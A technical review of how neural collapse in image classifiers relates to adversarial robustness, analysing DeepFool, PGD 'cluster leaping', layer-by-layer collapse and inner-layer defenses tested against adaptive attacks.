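The networks differ in more than their loss, so this pattern may not reflect a dose-response relation, in which faster collapse brings more robustness. In eight of the 15 pairs, the squared-error network has a different depth from its cross-entropy counterpart. For CIFAR-10, the earlier experiment used ResNet-18, which reached 89.4% test accuracy, and the later one used ResNet-50, which reached 76.4%. The medians in the table also cover different sets of data. On STL10, a dataset of larger photographs with few labeled examples, the ResNet and DenseNet networks sometimes collapsed more slowly or showed trends that did not match the other pairs.

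The final geometry is also unlikely to explain the difference between the losses, because it is much the same for both. In *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that every global minimum of squared error in the unconstrained features model is a collapsed simplex, as it is for cross-entropy. The proof requires at least as many features as classes, and suitable penalties on the weights, features and biases. Real networks never collapse completely, so the degree of collapse at a given epoch could still matter, as could anything else that the choice of loss affects.

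Han, Papyan and Donoho offer a theoretical reason to expect robustness to grow with collapse. They study the matrix $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}M$, which expresses the class means in units of the scatter within classes. Its smallest nonzero singular value measures the weakest separation between classes. In an idealized version of training with squared error, they prove that all the nonzero singular values grow without limit and become equal in the long run. The values grow with the fourth root of training time, so doubling them requires 16 times the training time. They argue that a larger smallest singular value makes the classes easier to separate under random and adversarial noise. As in Theorem 5, however, this noise acts on the features, not the pixels.

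### How far DeepFool can overshoot

DeepFool finds a perturbation that changes the label, but a smaller one may exist. The smallest perturbation reaches the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) treats these as separate goals and adds a projection step to DeepFool to meet the right-angle condition. Without this step, the average size of DeepFool's perturbations is only an upper limit on the true average distance to the boundary.

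The figures for squared error suggest that the overestimate can be very large. Subtracting any image from itself leaves the same blank input, and this perturbation is as long as the image. Every image that the network puts in a different class from the blank input therefore has a true fooling distance of at most 1, relative to the image's length. With ten classes of similar size, this holds for about nine images in ten.

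But in the seven squared-error pairs above the median, the score rose by at least 1.79 on average. For the true average distance to be that large, the remaining tenth of the images would need distances of about nine times their own length. That is hardly possible, because a perturbation of at most about twice an image's length can turn it into another image of similar length from a different class. DeepFool must therefore have overshot badly on at least some images.

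This argument assumes that the reported gains are differences in the score, which is the most natural reading. If they are proportional increases instead, the networks need not have had scores of this size. In that case, though, the median gain under cross-entropy was only 2.5% of the initial score, so the typical network hardly became more robust.

Collapse could itself cause DeepFool to overshoot. When features gather tightly around their class means, they may change very little close to an image and then abruptly farther away. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the network's feature climbs steeply from $-1$ to $1$ between $x=0.97$ and $x=0.99$. If the flat part beyond that is given a slight slope of 0.1, the feature at $x=1$ is 1, so the linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of $1/0.1=10$. DeepFool jumps to $x=-9$, where the label has changed, and stops. It returns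 a perturbation of 10, although the true distance is about 0.02.

If this happens in real networks, the score can rise with collapse even when the boundaries don't move. It might also explain why the faster-collapsing squared-error networks have such high scores. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 experiments test this explanation, but one could do so by running a stronger attack on the same saved networks and checking whether the distances still grow.

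### From an average distance to a fixed radius

Even if DeepFool's distances were exact, a higher average would not necessarily mean higher robust accuracy. If every image's fooling distance tripled from 0.01 to 0.03, the average would also triple, but accuracy under an attack with radius 0.05 would remain zero.

Papyan and colleagues standardized the pixel values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, and one unit corresponds to about 0.25 on the original scale from 0 to 1. The median gain of 0.0252 would therefore be an $\ell_2$ distance of roughly $0.0252\times55\times0.25\approx0.35$ on the original scale.

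To compare this with the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, treat the network as linear near an image. If $m$ is the gap between the two largest logits and $g$ is the gradient of that gap, the boundary lies at a distance of

$$\frac{m}{\|g\|_2}\ \text{in the } \ell_2 \text{ norm}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{m}{\|g\|_1}\ \text{in the } \ell_\infty \text{ norm}.$$

The norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If the 3,072 entries are distributed like Gaussian noise, this is about 44 times $\|g\|_2$. An image that just withstands a radius of 8/255 would then have an $\ell_2$ distance of about $44\times8/255\approx1.4$. The median gain is only a quarter of that. A network whose typical distance rose from 0.2 to 0.55 would still misclassify nearly all images at 8/255.

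The same gain would matter much more at the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, if the distances are real. Attacks at a fixed radius avoid this conversion.

### What else changes during the terminal phase

Collapse and the robustness score both rise over the same epochs, but several other things change too. Papyan and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after one third of training and again after two thirds (after one half and three quarters for ImageNet). They also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights in all layers and so could make the features less sensitive to the pixels. Accuracy on clean test images also improved in most of the networks. For VGG on STL10, it rose from 65.2% to 68.0% after the training error reached zero.

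The margins, or distances from the features to the decision boundaries, can also grow without any collapse. Papyan and colleagues discuss a theorem by Soudry and co-workers about a network whose features stay fixed while gradient descent trains the last layer with cross-entropy. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, the boundaries keep moving toward the position with the widest margin, even after the training error reaches zero. NC1 stays the same because it depends only on the features, but the smallest distance from a training feature to a boundary can increase. Longer training can therefore improve robustness to changes in the features even if they never collapse.

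Papyan and colleagues also measured collapse (NC1) on training images but robustness on test images. Han, Papyan and Donoho later found that the features of test images gather around their class means much more slowly than those of training images and end up more scattered. The near-complete collapse on the training set therefore overstates how collapsed the features were for the test images used in the attacks.

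### Separating collapse from training time

A better experiment would keep the architecture, data, loss, learning rates and number of epochs the same across networks, and vary only an added penalty that strengthens or weakens collapse. A strong attack at several fixed radii would measure each network's robustness. If collapse protects a network, the more collapsed networks should be more robust at the same epoch. If robustness rises just as much in networks whose clusters stay loose, collapse is not needed for the increase. Several runs for each setting would show how much the results vary by chance.

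Neither study ran this experiment, although Papyan and colleagues had the networks for a rough version. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and kept the one with the best final test accuracy for each pair of dataset and architecture. Comparing the other 459 could show whether networks that are more collapsed at a given epoch are also harder to fool. The learning rate would still be a confounder, since it can affect both collapse and robustness.

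Han, Adilova and colleagues changed the geometry directly by using a penalty to keep ResNet-18 from collapsing, but they did not attack the networks. Imposing a simplex on a network also changes the geometry directly, but it replaces the last layer.

In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), Han, Papyan and Donoho described predicting adversarial robustness from collapse as a task for future work.

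## What small attacks do to collapsed features

The DeepFool experiments measured collapse on training images but robustness on test images. Su and colleagues tested directly whether collapse protects a network by training networks until they collapsed and then attacking the training images, whose features had gathered at the class means. Small perturbations reduced the accuracy of fully collapsed networks to zero, and the attacked features ended up near the means of wrong classes.

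### Networks, data and attacks

The study trained two convolutional networks from random starting weights. VGG11 has eight convolutional blocks and a final linear layer. The pre-activation ResNet-18 normalizes its signals before each convolution, whereas the standard ResNet-18 does so afterward. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes, with photographs cropped to 160 by 160 pixels.

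Training lasted 400 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Both networks are large enough to fit every training image, and their clean features collapsed as expected. Su and colleagues trained each network three times and reported means and standard deviations.

They attacked with PGD, using these settings:

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Step size | Steps |
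| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 | 15/255 | 10 |
| ImageNette | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 2/255 | 5 |
| ImageNette | $\ell_2$ | 1536/255 | 360/255 | 5 |

The $\ell_2$ radius for ImageNette is twelve times the one for CIFAR, but an ImageNette image also has 25 times as many values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each value by about 5.5 on the 0 to 255 scale in an ImageNette image, and by about 2.3 in a CIFAR image. Most of the results for standardly trained networks are for the $\ell_\infty$ attack. On CIFAR, the $\ell_2$ attack appears mainly in the robust training experiments.

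The team recomputed the perturbations against the current network throughout training and calculated NC1 to NC4 on the attacked images. Gradient masking is not a concern here, because the attacks succeeded.

### Random noise of the same size

To test whether the size of an attack's change could disturb the simplex without its carefully chosen direction, Su and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every value in the image. On a CIFAR image, this noise typically has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, the maximum for the attack. It also changes about a third of the values by more than the attack is allowed to.

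The noise made the collapse metrics only slightly worse than on clean images. The curves were so close that Su and colleagues left the noise curves out of their plots for networks with standard training.

A linear approximation explains why two perturbations of similar size can have such different effects. Let $g$ again be the gradient of the gap between the two largest logits. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$ shifts every input value in the direction that closes the gap, so the gap shrinks by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Under noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the contributions of different values mostly cancel, and the gap changes by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Since $\|g\|_1$ is about 44 times $\|g\|_2$ by the earlier estimate, noise would have to change the gap by about 44 standard deviations to match the attack.

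The result supports half of the 2020 claim, that collapsed networks are stable against random noise. It does not show that collapse causes this stability, because the control included no uncollapsed network for comparison and the same cancellation would occur in any network with a similar gradient.

### Attacked features grouped by true class

Under attack, accuracy on the training images fell to 0%. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by each image's true class, they found neither tight clusters nor a simplex. The metrics kept converging during training for clean images but not for attacked ones. The team concluded that the class means of the attacked features formed no meaningful geometric structure.

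On CIFAR-10, the collapse metrics got steadily worse as the attack radius grew from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255, with step sizes scaled in proportion.

These results show that collapse is not sufficient for robustness at the standard radius of 8/255. It remains unclear whether the distance to the decision boundary grows somewhat during the terminal phase, as the DeepFool measurements suggested.

### How the choice of labels affects the metrics

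NC1 can be high on attacked images both when the attack has scattered the features and when every attacked feature sits exactly on a corner of the original simplex.

Suppose a network with ten classes has collapsed completely, with centered class means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$ of length 1. An attack then moves the features of each class onto the other nine class means, in equal shares. Because the ten vectors sum to zero, the new mean of class $c$ is

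$$\mu'_c=\frac19\sum_{j\ne c}\mu_j=-\frac19\,\mu_c.$$

The new mean points away from the old one and is a ninth as long. The between-class covariance is therefore $\Sigma_B/81$. The attacked features as a whole still occupy the ten corners in equal numbers, so their total covariance is $\Sigma_B$, as before the attack. Whatever is not between classes must be within them:

$$\Sigma'_W=\Sigma_B-\frac{1}{81}\Sigma_B=\frac{80}{81}\Sigma_B.$$

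The trace of $\Sigma_B^\dagger\Sigma_B$ equals the rank of $\Sigma_B$, which is 9 for ten classes. The metric is then

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\mathrm{Tr}\left(81\,\Sigma_B^\dagger\cdot\frac{80}{81}\,\Sigma_B\right)=80\times9=720.$$

NC1 was 0 before the attack. If we group the attacked features by the class the network predicts, each group sits on a single point and NC1 is 0 again. With a hundred classes, NC1 for features grouped by true label would be 970,200.

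NC1 also depends on how the attack distributes the images. If it moves all images of class 1 to the corner of class 2, all images of class 2 to the corner of class 3, and so on, with the last class moving to the corner of class 1, each true class stays together and NC1 remains 0. The table lists the values all the metrics would take in these idealized cases, using Su and colleagues' definitions and class means computed from the attacked features.

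| Metric | Even spread, true labels | Circular shift, true labels | Either attack, predicted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NC1 | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| NC2, lengths | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NC2, angles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NC3 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 0 |
| NC4, mismatch | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In all three columns the network is wrong about every image, and every feature lies exactly on a corner of the simplex.

Both NC2 metrics are 0 even in the first column, because the shrunken, reversed class means form a small simplex of their own. Su and colleagues found no such simplex under true labels, which suggests that real attacks do not spread images evenly. A slight preference for one corner is enough to break the pattern. If an attack sends 20% of class $c$ to the corner of class $k$ and 10% to each of the other eight, the mean of class $c$ becomes $0.1\mu_k-0.1\mu_c$, which points 42 degrees away from the mean under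 an even spread. When the images of a class lie on many distant corners, their mean is short, so small imbalances determine its direction.

The example may also explain why the metrics get worse as the radius grows. Suppose a weak attack moves the features of only some images in each class, again spreading them evenly over the other corners, and leaves the rest in place. NC1 is then 2.4 if 10% of the images are affected and about 37 if half are. NC1 can therefore rise because more features move to other corners, even if none land between corners.

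### Cluster leaping

Su and colleagues suspected that grouping the attacked features by true label hid some of the structure, so they regrouped them by predicted label. The collapse metrics NC1 to NC4 assume balanced classes, but the attack produces some wrong classes more often than others, and with 100 classes some may not occur at all. They therefore compared each group directly with the clean simplex instead of recomputing the metrics. For each predicted class, they measured the angle between the mean of the attacked features and the clean mean of that class, with both centered on the average of the clean features.

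The angles were generally small. Su and colleagues give 0.2 radians, or 11.4 degrees, as a yardstick, while different class means are more than 90 degrees apart. But the lengths of the predicted-class means varied from class to class. The pattern appeared on both datasets and in both architectures, in plots that each show one training run. Su and colleagues use the term "cluster leaping" for the way the attack pushes a feature away from its own class mean and close in angle to another.

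They point out that nothing in an untargeted attack specifies this outcome. The attack only raises the loss for the true class, and a feature could leave its class mean without approaching any other. The cross-entropy loss makes leaping plausible, though. If an attack moved a feature to the common center, all ten classes would get about the same probability, and the loss would be $\log 10\approx2.3$. At the corner of a wrong class, the network gives that class nearly all the probability, and the loss is much higher, about 11.1 if the class means have length 1 and the weight vectors have length 10. An attack that maximizes the loss should therefore end near a wrong class if the network is sensitive enough to changes in the pixels, but the angle between the feature and that class's mean may not be small.

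The small angles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because averaging can produce them. Suppose an attacked feature has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from its own class mean $\mu_i$ to another, $\mu_j$:

$$h=\mu_i+t(\mu_j-\mu_i).$$

The boundary is at $t=\tfrac12$. A feature that has only just crossed it forms an angle of 48 degrees with $\mu_j$, which is not a small deviation. But if the features assigned to class $j$ come in equal numbers from the nine other classes, their mean is

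$$\frac19\sum_{i\ne j}\big[(1-t)\mu_i+t\mu_j\big]=\frac{10t-1}{9}\,\mu_j.$$

This mean points exactly along $\mu_j$ for every $t$ above 0.1. Features that had barely crossed the boundary would therefore produce a predicted-class mean at an angle of zero, but with a length of only 0.44. Distinguishing a move to another corner from a short step over the boundary requires the lengths as well, or an attack that does not mix images from different classes.

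### A circular attack

Su and colleagues then ran a targeted attack that moved each image of class $i$ toward class $i+1$, and images of the last class toward the first. Every attack succeeded, so the predicted classes were as balanced as the true ones and the standard metrics applied again. The features assigned to each class also all came from one other class, so deviations from different original classes could not cancel out.

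In this design, grouping by true or predicted label gives the same groups under different names, so NC1 and NC2 are the same either way. The choice of label matters for NC3, which compares each group's mean with the weight vector of its class. Su and colleagues used the predicted class.

The metrics recovered only in part:

- The angles between class means (NC2) returned to those of a simplex.
- NC3 also went to zero, so the mean of each attacked group pointed in the direction of the target class's weight vector.
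- The lengths of the class means (NC2) stayed unequal on CIFAR-10.
- NC1 did not converge, which means that the features of a group remained scattered around their mean.

The two metrics that recovered, the angle metric and NC3, depend only on directions. Their values near zero are strong evidence of leaping, because a short step over the boundary would have left them higher. If every feature had stopped halfway between its own class and the target, neighboring groups in the circle would have shared a component, and the angle metric would have been about 0.22 and NC3 about 2.6.

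Su and colleagues also measured the angles between the clean class means and the means of the attacked groups, with and without subtracting the global mean, and confirmed that the attacked simplex lies close to the original. They reached the same conclusions on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

Su and colleagues describe the attacked features as forming a less concentrated structure, with unequal lengths, around the original simplex. This fits the metrics better than the statement in their introduction that attacked points end up almost exactly at the target vertex. That statement is true of the direction of the group means but too strong for individual images, since neither the lengths nor the scatter recovered.

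The cross-entropy loss may explain the unequal lengths, though the study did not test this. During training, weight decay limits the size of the features, and all images of a class share the same network. An attack has neither constraint, and its loss has no optimum at the vertex, because moving the feature further in the target direction makes the network still more confident. How far the feature moves depends on how strongly the network responds to that image's pixels, which may differ between pairs of classes.

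The leaps also show roughly how sensitive these networks are to their input. With class means of length 1, a feature that leaps from one corner to another moves 1.49, while the perturbation of a CIFAR image has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74. The feature therefore moves at least 0.86 for each unit of change in the pixels, twice the limit on $L$ that would guarantee safety at this radius. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated CIFAR images are roughly 20 apart. With less than a tenth of that change in the pixels, the attack moves a feature as far as replacing the image with one from another class would.

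### The nearest-class-center rule under attack

The nearest-class-center rule can fail on an attacked image by giving the wrong label or by disagreeing with the network. Cluster leaping causes the wrong label, but not necessarily disagreement. If an attack moves the feature of a cat image close to the truck class mean, both the rule and the network label the image a truck.

In a perfectly collapsed network, the network and the nearest-class-mean rule agree on every input. The derivation of NC4 from the other properties does not assume that the feature belongs to a training image or lies near a class mean, so a rule that uses the clean training means also gives the same answer as the network on attacked images. Real networks collapse only approximately, so the two can disagree near the decision boundaries.

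Su and colleagues computed the NC4 metric on attacked images using class means taken from the attacked features, so it does not measure this agreement. In the example with the even spread, the rule with clean means agrees with the network on every image, but the metric gives a mismatch of 100%. This is because the attacked mean of each class points away from that class's corner, so a feature on the corner is closer to all nine other means than to its own.

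They also defined a matching rate that does use the clean class means. For training images, they report that its curve under attack overlaps with the accuracy of the nearest-class-center rule. The plotted rate most likely compares the rule with the network's answers on the clean images, which are the true labels. If it used the network's answers on the attacked images, the two curves should differ, because the network is wrong about all of those images and so disagrees with the rule wherever the rule is right. After a leap, the rule's accuracy in the last layer should be close to zero and its agreement with the network close to 100%. If the rate did use the clean answers, the study has no direct measurement of how often the rule and the network agree under attack.

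Replacing the last layer of a collapsed network with the nearest-class-center rule would not defend against these attacks, because the attacks have already moved the features. Classifying by the class centers of earlier layers could help, since attacked images are still closer to their own class there.

### Other networks and other attacks

Most of the detail about cluster leaping comes from Su and colleagues alone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence for the basic pattern in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* They attacked CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255 with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and compared features with class centers by cosine similarity. They report that attacked features shift from the correct class to the wrong one as they pass through the network, and are close to the wrong class in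 the last layers.

They also provide a rough comparison between degrees of collapse. Their ResNet-20 showed tight clusters in its last several layers, while their ResNet-18 had no marked clustering. After standard training, the two networks had almost identical accuracy under attack, at 4.91% and 4.9%. The architectures differ in other ways, but the more collapsed network had no visible advantage.

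An attacked feature close to the wrong class mean should also give a confident prediction, which makes the error hard to detect from the network's output. Results from software testing are consistent with this. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlabeled images to put those a network misclassifies first. The method saves copies of the network during training and selects 30 that differ in how evenly their classifier weights are spaced. It then looks for images that these copies classify differently from the final network, and adds a term for low confidence.

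The tests on attacked images combined the output of four attacks. A score of 1 means that all misclassified images come before all others in the ranking. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a random order scored 0.748, ranking by the final network's uncertainty scored 0.836, and the paper's method scored 0.926. Averaged over six dataset-network pairs, the paper's method scored 0.937, second to a method that learns from training dynamics, which scored 0.946. Among the first 500 images, however, the paper's method did slightly worse than several simple confidence scores.

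Despite the title, "instability" here means that predictions change between copies of the network, not that the simplex breaks under attack. Liu and colleagues did not measure where attacked features go. A perturbation designed for the final network may work less well on earlier copies, which would make their predictions differ whether or not the features had collapsed.

Data poisoning is a closer parallel to cluster leaping. An attacker plants altered images in the training set so that the network learns to assign any image with a certain trigger to a target class. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports that, in the feature space of a CIFAR-10 network, the clean means of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 from the clean mean of the target class. With the trigger added to their images, the means of those nine classes were only 1.1 to 1.8 from the same point.

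The triggered features were also more tightly packed than clean ones, while the features in Su and colleagues' circular attack stayed scattered. This may be because a poisoned network is trained on triggered images with the target label, so their features can collapse along with the rest of that class. A standardly trained network is never trained on the perturbed images that PGD produces.

### Tighter clusters without robustness

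None of these experiments varied collapse while keeping the rest of the training the same. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, came closer in a study of active learning, where an algorithm chooses images for people to label. The method adds a penalty when features scatter too widely within classes compared with the distance between classes. Alqithami trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the penalty, from the same starting weights.

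In the most successful version, the penalty lowered the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter from about 4.0 to 1.6 and clean accuracy rose from 71.5% to 73.4%, but robustness did not improve. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, every network in the comparison, with or without the penalty, classified at most one of 5,000 validation images correctly.

This result shows that tighter classes and better clean accuracy can coexist with almost no robustness, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. When every network scores close to zero, the attack is too strong to reveal differences between them, though a smaller radius might reveal some. A scatter ratio of 1.6 is also far from full collapse.

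Alqithami also proved that the layout of the clean features cannot guarantee any minimum level of robustness. The proof uses four points in a square, two from each class, with the classes a horizontal distance of 1/2 apart. In the simplest network, the main feature changes linearly from one class to the other, so the boundary lies halfway and each point is 1/4 away from it. Alqithami then adds a narrow spike beside each class, which reverses the feature's sign there. The spikes are zero at the four points, so the clean features, logits and loss stay the same. But moving each point sideways by half the width of a spike changes all four predictions, and the spikes can be arbitrarily narrow.

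The construction illustrates the same point as the steep one-dimensional function, but for networks built from standard components and with a fixed last layer. It does not show that trained networks contain such spikes. Alqithami notes that finding the mechanism in real networks would require measuring margins, feature movements and attack success together.

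## How attacked images move through the layers

Attacked images move toward a wrong class mostly in the late layers of a network. In the early layers of a network with standard training, attacked images are grouped by class about as well as clean ones. A simple classifier applied to the features of an early layer labels about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the full network labels almost none correctly.

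Some defenses try to exploit this apparent hidden robustness. However, the attacks in these experiments targeted only the final output, and attacks aimed at an inner layer do fool that layer.

### Collapse from layer to layer

Researchers can compute NC1 at any layer by treating that layer's output for each image as one long vector. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, did this for every layer of several trained networks. (Weijie Su is not the Su who led the attack experiments.) With $D_0$ for the value on the raw images and $D_l$ for the value after layer $l$, they found that

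$$D_l\approx\rho^l D_0,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

Each layer thus shrinks the scatter within classes, relative to the spread between classes, by about the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on small pictures of clothing, $\rho$ was 0.818. $D$ therefore halves every three and a half layers and falls to about 2% of its initial value after 19 layers.

The pattern emerges late in training, but before neural collapse, and depends on batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. It is less clear in ResNet-18 than in shallower residual networks. In *Are all layers created equal*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) found that the deeper layers of larger models add much more to collapse than other layers, and that the middle layers of very deep models add little. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) derives that, under certain conditions,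 a similar ratio falls at least geometrically with depth in networks without nonlinearities. So collapse generally increases with depth on clean data, but not always in equal steps.

He and Su also argue that their law makes networks more robust to changes in the weights, but their argument does not cover changes to the input. Two layers with factors of 0.5 each reduce $D$ to a quarter, and so do two layers with factors of 0.25 and 1. If a change in the weights adds 0.01 to every factor, the overall ratio rises by 0.0101 in the first case and by 0.0126 in the second. Equal factors are therefore the most stable choice.

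### Attacked images in the inner layers

Su and colleagues measured NC1, NC2 and NC4 in their fully trained networks, using the features after each of the eight convolutional blocks of VGG11, and after the first convolution and each of the four residual blocks of ResNet-18. On clean images, NC1 fell steadily with depth, but more slowly in adversarially trained networks than in standardly trained ones.

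In the networks with standard training, attacked and clean images had about the same NC1 in the early layers, but their values diverged in later layers. The CIFAR-100 results led to the same conclusions. Both sets of features are still widely scattered in the early layers, so the similar values there do not indicate tight clusters.

NC1 is not enough to support Su and colleagues' suggestion that clean and attacked images are indistinguishable in the early layers. Suppose one number in the feature vector is 0 for every clean image and 1 for every attacked one. That number would identify every attacked image, but it would not change NC1, because it does not vary among the attacked images.

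In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) projected the features of a ResNet-50 onto two dimensions. The distributions of clean and attacked images already differed substantially after the first of four blocks, and they hardly overlapped after the last. An attack can therefore clearly change an image's features in the early layers, before it moves the image to another class.

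The lack of overlap after the last block is consistent with cluster leaping, in which mainly the directions of the group means match while individual features stay scattered. Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted features from single positions in the image, before the network averages them into one vector.

By the earlier estimates for CIFAR images, the perturbation is about 9% of the distance between two unrelated images in pixel space, but it covers the full distance between two classes in the last layer. Relative to the distance between images, it grows more than elevenfold. If the growth were even across VGG11's eight blocks, it would be about 36% per block, and the feature would pass the halfway point between the classes only in the sixth block. Su and colleagues did not measure this growth, and it need not be even. But it must happen in the same layers that pull clean images of a class together,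 so the network magnifies the attacker's chosen change while it shrinks ordinary differences within a class.

### A classifier built from an early layer

The nearest-class-center rule can be applied at any layer, using the class means of the clean training features at that layer. When Su and colleagues applied it to early layers of their standardly trained networks, it correctly classified about 40% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in both the training and test sets, compared with 10% for random guessing.

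Sun and colleagues found much the same using cosine similarity instead of distance. In their ResNet-20, accuracy on attacked test images was above 35% at each of three early and middle layers, compared with about 5% for the full network.

Early layers are less accurate on clean images, however, because the classes overlap more there. Both papers plot clean accuracy layer by layer but don't give the numbers for the layers that do best under attack. Those numbers affect how to interpret the 40% accuracy under attack. If an early layer classifies 50% of clean images correctly, the attack lowers its accuracy by only ten percentage points, but the layer was a poor classifier to begin with. If it classifies 80% correctly, the attack halves its accuracy.

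Sun and colleagues report clean accuracies of 82.77% for ResNet-20 and 80.01% for ResNet-18, but these are for a two-stage system. A detector first decides whether an image looks attacked. If it does, the inner layers vote on its label; otherwise, the full network classifies it. The full networks reach about 92% on clean images, so the system loses 9 and 12 percentage points. At least that share of clean images must have gone to the inner layers and been mislabeled there.

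The two-stage system classified 44.17% of attacked images correctly with the tightly clustered ResNet-20 and 46.1% with the ResNet-18. This comparison gives no sign that tighter clustering in the later layers makes the inner layers much more or less useful. Su and colleagues had wondered whether the different degree of clustering in early layers might itself help robustness, or whether the features there are just more stable. Comparing two architectures cannot settle that question.

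In Su's experiments, the early-layer rule did better in standardly trained networks than in adversarially trained ones. The team warns that the two figures are not directly comparable but doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that each network faced perturbations computed against itself, so the two rules classified different images. An attacker can fool a standardly trained network by exploiting its sensitive later layers, which may leave the early features mostly intact. Adversarial training reduces that sensitivity, so a perturbation that raises the loss may have to alter features that are important for recognizing the object, which could also mislead the early layers. A fair comparison would require attacking the early-layer rule itself in both networks, at the same radius.

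### Attacks aimed at an inner layer

The perturbations in these experiments raise the loss at the network's final output. The 40% therefore measures how poorly the attack transfers to a classifier it did not target, and is only an upper bound on that classifier's robust accuracy.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, adapted an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 to CIFAR-10. At each layer, they trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the class from that layer's features. When they attacked the network's final output at a radius of 8/255, the accuracy of most probes fell only slightly. The probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the very last layers.

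They then aimed the attack at five individual layers, from the first to the last. In each case, accuracy at the attacked layer dropped to zero, but the attack mainly affected probes near that layer. Early layers and the final output therefore withstand attacks on each other for much the same reason.

The nearest-class-center rule is also a linear classifier, since

$$\arg\min_c\|h-\mu_c\|=\arg\max_c\left(\langle\mu_c,h\rangle-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2\right).$$

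It differs from a trained probe only in its weights and biases, so a direct attack would probably reduce its accuracy sharply too. Neither Su's nor Sun's team reports such an attack.

A probe can do poorly even if the layer beneath it is not at fault, because a better classifier might use the same features more robustly. To test this possibility, Siddiqui and Breuel froze the early layers of standardly trained networks, reset the later layers and trained those adversarially. The networks did not become robust, even though the later layers could learn any helpful use of the early features. Robustness improved strongly when they instead froze the later layers and retrained the early ones adversarially.

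The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Retraining only the first two of six modules of adversarially trained networks on clean images removed the robustness but hardly changed clean accuracy. The pattern held for two VGG and two ResNet networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where only ResNet-50 was tested, the middle modules also had a large effect.

The later layers magnify the perturbation, but adversarially training only those layers does not make the network robust. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that standard training produces robust early layers and fragile late ones.

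The robustness of a single layer is hard even to define. One approach, which Wang and Cullina (2026) attribute to Bhagoji and co-workers in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, looks for the smallest perturbations that give two images identical features. If an attacker can give images of a cat and a truck the same features at some layer, no later layer can tell them apart. But by this measure, a layer that never maps two different images to the same features is perfectly robust, because later layers could in principle undo whatever it did.

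Inner layers usually have more than enough dimensions to keep all images distinct. The first residual stage of Sun's ResNet-18 outputs 16,384 numbers for an image of only 3,072. The method therefore identifies problems only in layers that reduce the number of dimensions. Wang and Cullina propose first applying a random projection to fewer dimensions, which also gives informative results for the large inner layers.

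### Defenses that read inner layers

On ResNet-18, Sun and colleagues' system reached 80.01% accuracy on clean images and 46.1% on attacked ones, compared with 78.48% and 50.74% for adversarial training. The team concludes that ordinary networks have inherent robustness. But the attack on their system targeted the original network, not the detector or the inner-layer vote, while the attack on the adversarially trained network targeted the output that network used for its decisions. The team also chose the layers for the vote by their accuracy on attacked images, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would with layers chosen in advance.

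Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a more elaborate defense that makes the attacker fool several layers at once. Their network receives four versions of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts. Probes at the inner layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. For each class, it then takes a high score across the layers but not the highest, typically the third highest, so that one badly fooled layer cannot decide the outcome.

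Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network with only the multi-resolution input reached 41.4% robust accuracy. Combining its inner layers raised this to 53.1%, and an ensemble of three such networks reached 71.9%. These figures come from only 128 test images. On CIFAR-100, the same steps gave 25.0%, 46.3% and 48.2%, the last of which was above the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. None of these networks was adversarially trained.

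Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the defense with adaptive attacks. They trained their own copies with the published code and measured these accuracies on 100 test images per dataset:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

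Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking, which the random changes to the image and the CrossMax rule caused. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered masking very unlikely after comparing variants of the rule. Zhang and colleagues also ran a standard check by modifying the classifier so that every image had an adversarial example within the attack's reach. The original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support the claimed accuracy.

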